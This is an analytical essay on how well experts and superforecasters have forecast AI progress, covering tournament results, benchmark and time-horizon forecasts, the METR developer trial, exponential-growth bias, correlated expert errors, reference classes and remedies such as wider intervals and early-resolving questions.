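Forecasters find it harder to outperform simple rules than to outperform other people. In the tournament, individual participants did not outperform a rule that predicted no change, or one that predicted current trends would continue. The group median may have outperformed the no-change rule, but it did not outperform the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured such rules.

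For all five AI benchmarks and for revenue, the median forecast in the 2025 survey was closer to the outcome than an assumption of no change would have been. The difference was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was off by 7 points and assuming no change would have been off by 9. The exception was public concern, where the median forecast was off by 1.4 points and assuming no change would have been off by about 0.2.

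In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues fitted a straight trend line to the accuracy of language models on ForecastBench and extrapolated it. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081, and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The trend implied that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. According to Telling the Future, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters.

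That is a good result for the trend line, but the test was easy because the interval was 25 months wide for an event about a year away. The announcement also meant that the scores were statistically indistinguishable, and improving systems reach that point before their average score catches up. On Metaculus, the best team of bots nearly matched the professionals in summer 2026, but Wilson reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

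Respondents to the 2025 survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level by the end of the year for three kinds of danger. The median probabilities were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for autonomous AI, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the level for all three. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Because there were only three questions, all settled by the same company, the score is weak evidence of the respondents' skill.

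### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

Few forecasts by LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, have been resolved, and the early results also show underestimates. In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published the forecasts. That score counts under the question's rules, so the result for 2026 will be at least 33%.

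Progress that was expected to take five years came almost immediately, but the forecast was wrong by only three problems. As one reader noted, the set contained only 15. When the panel answered, the four best systems had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The median expert in effect predicted that the best system would solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The test's organisers also change the problems regularly, and a new set may be harder.

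The panel's forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 may also turn out too low. The experts' and superforecasters' medians, 3.4 and 3.5 hours, implied a doubling time of about seven months. A doubling time of four months would instead give a horizon of about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The public's median was 3 hours, which was already too low before the survey closed, because METR announced a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened. The experts and superforecasters could still be right, since their question asks about the whole year.

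Individual forecasters have had similar trouble. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), its author's mid-January forecast of that year's 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. The author had also predicted that AI systems would be unable to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems produced a run of new theorems, this prediction seemed to have failed too, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

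Even the outcome of a benchmark question can depend on a rule that most readers never see. Shortly after Steinhardt's 2023 forecasts closed, researchers reported that GPT-4 had scored 84.3% on MATH when allowed to run code. The score didn't count under the rules of a related Metaculus question because the human baseline had been set without calculators.

### When forecasters expected too much

The clearest overestimate of AI's usefulness comes from a randomised trial by METR, which Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) summarise in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they already knew, with or without AI tools from early 2025. They expected the tools to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

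The forecasters in this study were predicting the effect on their own work, and they got its direction wrong. METR assigned the tools at random, so differences in task difficulty are unlikely to explain the result. But the 246 tasks came from only 16 people, so one developer's habits could affect many results. The finding may also not apply to beginners, unfamiliar projects or later tools.

METR's later study with newer agents gave raw estimates consistent with a speed-up. The AI Futures Project's lowest uplift figures come from this study. Salman and colleagues note that METR couldn't give a firm estimate because of participant selection and unreliable measurements of working time. The first trial is therefore good evidence that developers misjudged the tools of early 2025, but not that AI slows developers down now. The trial is also a reason to be cautious about the surveys in which AI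 companies' employees estimate their own speed-up.

Forecasters have also overestimated other things. The 2025 survey's median forecast for public concern was more than three times the true figure, and a few respondents expected over 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's main problem. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts had been too pessimistic about wind power, so adjusting all technology forecasts in the same direction would not reliably correct them.

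The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 checkable predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. By its own count, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 did not. Because each prediction names an event or threshold with a deadline, a failure usually means that something didn't happen in time. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so the 48% success rate can't show whether they were overconfident. That rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance.

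### How many tests the record contains

The forecasts described here cover about twenty different quantities, not counting the State of AI Report's predictions, but far fewer are independent. MATH and MMLU each appear in the Hypermind contest, Steinhardt's comparison and the tournament, and the same few language models drove the results each time. The 2025 benchmarks are also linked, since OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, raised the best score from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The whole record contains perhaps five or six independent surprises.

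Even good forecasters can look bad when judged on so few outcomes. Someone whose 90% ranges are perfectly calibrated still has an 11% chance of missing at least two of six independent outcomes. The underestimates of benchmark scores are stronger evidence of a real bias than that calculation suggests, because separate groups made the same mistake in 2021, 2022 and 2025. But respondents to the 2025 survey came close on several benchmarks, so the error is not inevitable.

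Almost all the scored forecasts looked less than three years ahead. Few longer-term forecasts have come due. One was the RAND automation panel's median forecast of 1990 for a machine that could excel at IQ tests, which was too early. Short-term results may not show whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100.

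The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

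## Why experts lose calibration on unprecedented systems

An expert with a good calibration score can still give bad ranges for the date when AI first reaches some capability. One reason is that few people can picture compound growth. But even a perfect reasoner would have difficulty, because the tests keep changing, the precedents conflict, and everyone on the panel has read the same few charts.

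### Good scores on near questions

Calibration questions have to resolve soon to be useful, so they mostly concern conditions like today's. An expert can do well on them by assuming that next quarter will resemble the last one. The same assumption won't work when she forecasts a system unlike any before it.

People learn to give accurate probabilities by finding out soon and often whether they were right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows the next day whether it rained. Someone who gave a 70% chance in 2020 that AI would outperform people at every task by 2050 has had almost no feedback. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research for the view that experts need such feedback to turn knowledge into accurate judgements.

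Their study is a rare test of forecasts 25 years ahead. In 1988 and again in 1997, forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance of secession or a border change in 40 cases. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better:

| Topic | Specialists | Other forecasters | Yearly growth in error |
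|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

The nuclear specialists outperformed the other forecasters. They also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of change for each period, which nobody could have known at the time. Specialists on borders had no advantage, and as forecasts reached further ahead, errors on that topic grew 2.5 times as fast as on the nuclear topic. Accuracy lasted longer on the topic where specialists had a short-range advantage, which is the best available evidence that short-range skill can carry over to longer ranges.

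But that pattern comes from two topics, and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose quantities that change slowly. Only 15 of the forecasters were nuclear specialists, and only three countries changed status. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb by 2022, and would have vanished if there had been a nuclear war. AI forecasters have to predict quantities that can double within months, so the study is only weak evidence for trusting short-term scores.

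AI outcomes also depend on what people decide to do. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist where behaviour largely determines the outcome. Forecasts can also influence that behaviour. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate. Chip companies adopted it as a target, which helped make it true. An analyst can partly avoid this problem by asking experts for dates under stated conditions, such as continued growth in spending, and asking separately how likely those conditions are.

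### Compound growth

Suppose the length of task that an AI system can complete doubles every four months, growing from one hour to eight in the first year. Someone who expects the same seven-hour gain in each of the next two years will forecast 22 hours after three years, when steady doubling would give 512.

Experiments suggest that people commonly underestimate exponential growth. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, report that people grossly underestimated it in both numbers and graphs, but did considerably better with decreasing series. In another experiment, 521 people extended linear trends on scatterplots accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

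The most dramatic figures for this bias are unreliable. Teichman and Zamir (2022) cite an experiment in which 90% of participants gave answers below half the correct value, and two thirds gave answers below a tenth of it. Critics have since found three serious flaws in the experiment's design, so those percentages are weak evidence of the bias's true size.

AI experts are also better prepared than most participants in such experiments. In the scatterplot study, mathematical knowledge and a logarithmic scale both reduced the error, and AI researchers usually have both. Nobody seems to have tested them directly. The LEAP panel's forecast that AI would reach 8-hour tasks only by 2030 fits the bias, but it also fits a considered belief that progress will slow down. That belief could be right, since Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that most real growth eventually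 meets a limit, so an S-shaped curve may fit the long run better.

The analyst can reduce the bias with little effort. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, the bias was much smaller when people read about doubling times instead of growth rates. An analyst could therefore ask the expert for a doubling time, show her what it implies for 2030, and let her revise either number. A calculator alone is not enough, because it can fix only errors of arithmetic. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, distinguishes these from a misunderstanding of how exponential growth works.

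Probabilities compound too. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

Tetlock and colleagues use the example of a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war, which compounds to 63% over a century. People who average the yearly chances answer 1%, and people who add them answer 100%. A forecaster who gives a capability a 10% chance of arriving in any given year implies a 41% chance within five years and 65% within ten. If she gives 20% for the decade when asked directly, the facilitator should show her both the 20% and the 65%.

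### Twenty experts who read the same charts

As with simulated panels, averaging can't remove an error that all the experts make. Suppose each of *n* experts makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. The error of their average has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent experts has an error variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the panel is worth:

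*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

With twenty experts and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or 1.9. Recruiting more people barely helps:

| Panel size | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However large the panel, it can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, which is two at a correlation of 0.5.

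Shared errors are also hard to detect, because they don't produce disagreement. Suppose an analyst uses the spread of twenty answers to calculate the uncertainty of their average, as if the experts were independent. If the correlation between experts is 0.5, the resulting interval is 4.6 times too narrow. An equal-weight linear pool avoids this mistake, since it doesn't become narrower just because more people agree. But if every expert's distribution is five years too late, the pool will also be five years too late.

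The 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody has measured the figure for AI dates, but it could well be that high. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors, and separate groups have underestimated the same benchmarks. But experts may also agree because they share good evidence, and the formula penalises only shared errors. An analyst with 15 resolved calibration questions could estimate the figure roughly by checking how often pairs of experts erred in the same direction.

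Choosing people with different sources of information helps more than choosing more people. Four experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 are about as informative as three independent experts, and more informative than any number of experts whose errors correlate at 0.5. This is a further reason to prefer a small mixed panel to twenty researchers from the same few laboratories.

### Which precedents count

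Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. For something new, they have to decide what counts as similar. Tetlock and colleagues faced this choice even with nuclear weapons. Of the 21 candidates on their 1988 list, three declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years, a rate of 14%. If they had listed all of the world's roughly 200 countries, the rate would have been about 1.5%.

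The choice of comparison class can matter even more for AI. For the question "Will AI systems outperform people at every task by the end of 2036?", one reasonable class is the years of AI research so far. The field dates from a 1956 workshop, so it has had about 70 years without success. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, gives the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* years of failure as *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With *m* = 10 and *n* = 70, that is 12%.

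Another reasonable class is tests on which people outperformed AI systems at release. Suppose AI systems caught up with people within ten years on 18 of 20 such tests. The same rule then gives a 19/22, or 86%, chance that they will catch up on the next test within ten years.

Both classes have faults. Counting years treats 1960 and 2026 as equally good opportunities, although developers now have far more money and computing power. Counting tests favours skills that are easy to grade, and one test covers far less than "every task". Averaging the two estimates gives 49%, which neither class supports.

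The history of AI forecasting also supports both sides. Extending a trend worked for chess, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that most forecasts of general machine intelligence did badly, perhaps because their targets were so vague. Extending METR's time horizons to month-long tasks uses a numerical scale, as the chess forecasts did, but the target is nearly as broad as those in the earlier forecasts that did badly.

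More data about AI won't necessarily settle which comparison class to use. The best an analyst can do is ask each expert to name her comparison classes and their weights before giving a probability, then publish the probability under each class. Readers can then see whether two experts disagree about the facts or only about which precedents are relevant.

### Tests that stop measuring

Forecasts about AI usually predict results on a test, and that test may stop being informative. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a panel forecasting month-long horizons is forecasting something nobody can yet measure well.

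When a system solves all of a test's longest tasks, the test can set only a lower limit on the system's time horizon. Suppose there are ten such tasks, each of which takes a person 16 hours, and the system solves them all. Its true success rate on tasks of that length could still be as low as 74%. If its odds of success roughly halve each time task length doubles, that rate implies a 50% time horizon of about 45 hours. If its true success rate is close to 100%, the horizon could be almost any length above that.

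When METR or another evaluator replaces a test used in a forecast, an expert can be right about AI and still score badly because the new tasks are harder. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy found a similar problem in old long-range forecasts. Statistics that an agency collected reliably when someone made the forecast may no longer exist when it is time to check the forecast.

Experts may also not know how a score was produced. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's result. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard differed substantially from the one it released. Forecasting those scores required predicting the companies' conduct as well as their models' abilities.

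Saturated tests also make poor calibration questions, because anyone can give a narrow and accurate range for the next score, and the analyst will mistake this for skill.

Comparisons with human performance are becoming less stable too. Jackson and colleagues point out that as people use AI more in their ordinary work, it will become harder to measure how well they would do without it. Without a controlled trial, forecasts of how much AI helps may then have no reliable baseline.

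Careful wording solves part of the problem. Question writers can name a version of the test, say who will judge the outcome if that version disappears, and ask separately how likely it is to disappear. Sarma and colleagues also recommend private test questions and benchmarks that add new questions every month. These should last longer, though frequent changes make it harder to compare scores over time.

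### Too few people who know both subjects

Many questions about AI also depend on another subject, such as computer crime, biology or the price of skilled labour. At the 2026 workshop on risk modelling that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants said that meaningful estimates require people who know both subjects well, and that such people are even scarcer than ordinary specialists.

An expert who knows only half of a problem must still make an assumption about the other half, and may not notice how uncertain it is. A biologist may accurately judge which laboratory steps beginners fail at, but picture them using last year's chatbot. An AI researcher may know what the next model can do, but think a beginner needs only written instructions. Each may give a narrow range because they are thinking about the part they know well.

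Workshop participants suggested generalist forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. They thought good generalists could compete with specialists on some questions, but it remains unclear whether generalists can judge something as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight each kind of expertise deserves in forecasts of general intelligence. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from past predictions that had failed.

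The shortage of people who know both subjects also makes shared errors more likely, because the same few people will sit on every panel. The shortage should ease, since Jackson and colleagues expect knowledge of how AI systems work in practice to spread. Until then, an analyst can pair people who each know one subject and have them explain it to each other before either gives a number.

### How well the remedies work

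Questions that resolve early are the most promising remedy, because they give experts feedback and help analysts notice when a forecast is going wrong. Sarma and colleagues propose deciding in advance which events should make planners reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Tetlock and colleagues would go further and have rival schools agree beforehand on questions they expect to answer differently, with public scorecards so that the losers have to admit they were wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether accuracy on early questions predicts accuracy on distant ones. The nuclear specialists' advantage lasted 25 years, but in the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk.

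Asking the panel again every few months keeps a forecast current, which matters when the length of the tasks AI handles can grow eightfold in a year. But repetition may do little to correct an error the experts share. Wind experts underestimated cost declines in 2015, and in 2020 they still expected much the same percentage declines.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several competing models and comparing the results. In weather forecasting, combining models according to their past accuracy has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than the raw set of models. Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but models of AI timelines have no such record of accuracy on which to base the weights. They also tend to share data and authors, which can make their errors correlated. Three models whose errors correlate at 0.8 provide only as much information as 1.15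 independent ones. Comparison is still useful because the points where models diverge show which assumptions matter most. Two models may also give different estimates of a risk but point to the same one of three precautions as the most effective, and a planner may not need to know more than that.

Widening the intervals corrects overconfidence directly. If a panel's 90% ranges have contained the true value only 60% of the time, and the errors follow a bell curve, the ranges should be about twice as wide. This is easy and probably right for most panels, but the size of the correction has to be estimated from questions that have already resolved, which were mostly short-term. Widening is also an inefficient way to correct bias. If every median is too low by one standard deviation, 90% ranges that would be calibrated for an unbiased expert contain the true value only 74% of the time. Shifting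 the medians would fix this without making the forecast vaguer, if the analyst knew which way to shift them.

Published rationales have changed minds less than one might hope. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did not materially change each other's views, despite four months of discussion. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI. Rationales are still worth publishing because they let outsiders check which comparison class, trend or definition an expert relied on. From a probability of 5% alone, readers can't tell whether the expert misread the question or thought AI would stall.

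### Whether to state precise probabilities

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios and to spend less effort debating exact probabilities. They draw on defence planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or a large terrorist attack without first agreeing on how likely either is, because both are plausible and would have severe consequences. A figure such as 37% may also suggest knowledge that nobody has. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop had a similar worry about detailed models, and thought that combining several weak sources of evidence might at least give the right order of magnitude.

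Planners can't prepare for everything, so they have to judge which scenarios are likely. Calling a scenario "plausible" is a vague judgement of its probability. Two officials can agree that an event is "a serious possibility" without discovering that one means 5% and the other 50%. Numerical forecasts can also be scored. Forecasters who gave percentages in 2021 for AI progress in mathematics were shown to be wrong, and others learned from their mistakes. Nobody could have shown them wrong if they had said only that AI "might" improve quickly.

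How much precision a planner needs depends on the decision. Suppose an evaluator can spend $1 million now on writing month-long test tasks, which would save $10 million of rushed work if AI systems need such tests by 2028. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of needing them by then is above 10%. If the experts' answers range from 20% to 60%, all of them justify the spending, so further argument about the number is a waste of time. But if they range from 2% to 30%, the decision depends on the number, and the evaluator still has to decide even if nobody will state one.

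The purpose of an estimate also affects which end of the range matters. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a regulator setting a limit on risk may need cautious assumptions and an upper estimate, while someone choosing between precautions often needs only a lower estimate or the direction of the effect.

On balance, the arguments against precise probabilities are stronger as arguments against publishing only one probability. An expert who answers "12% if I count years of research, 86% if I count tests, and about 40% overall" gives analysts a number they can score and shows how little evidence supports it. Experts can round the overall figure to the nearest ten percentage points without losing information, because no one can tell 37% from 40% on a question like this. Small probabilities need finer steps. In the nuclear study, forecasters could answer only in ten-point steps, and 65% of their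 answers were zero.
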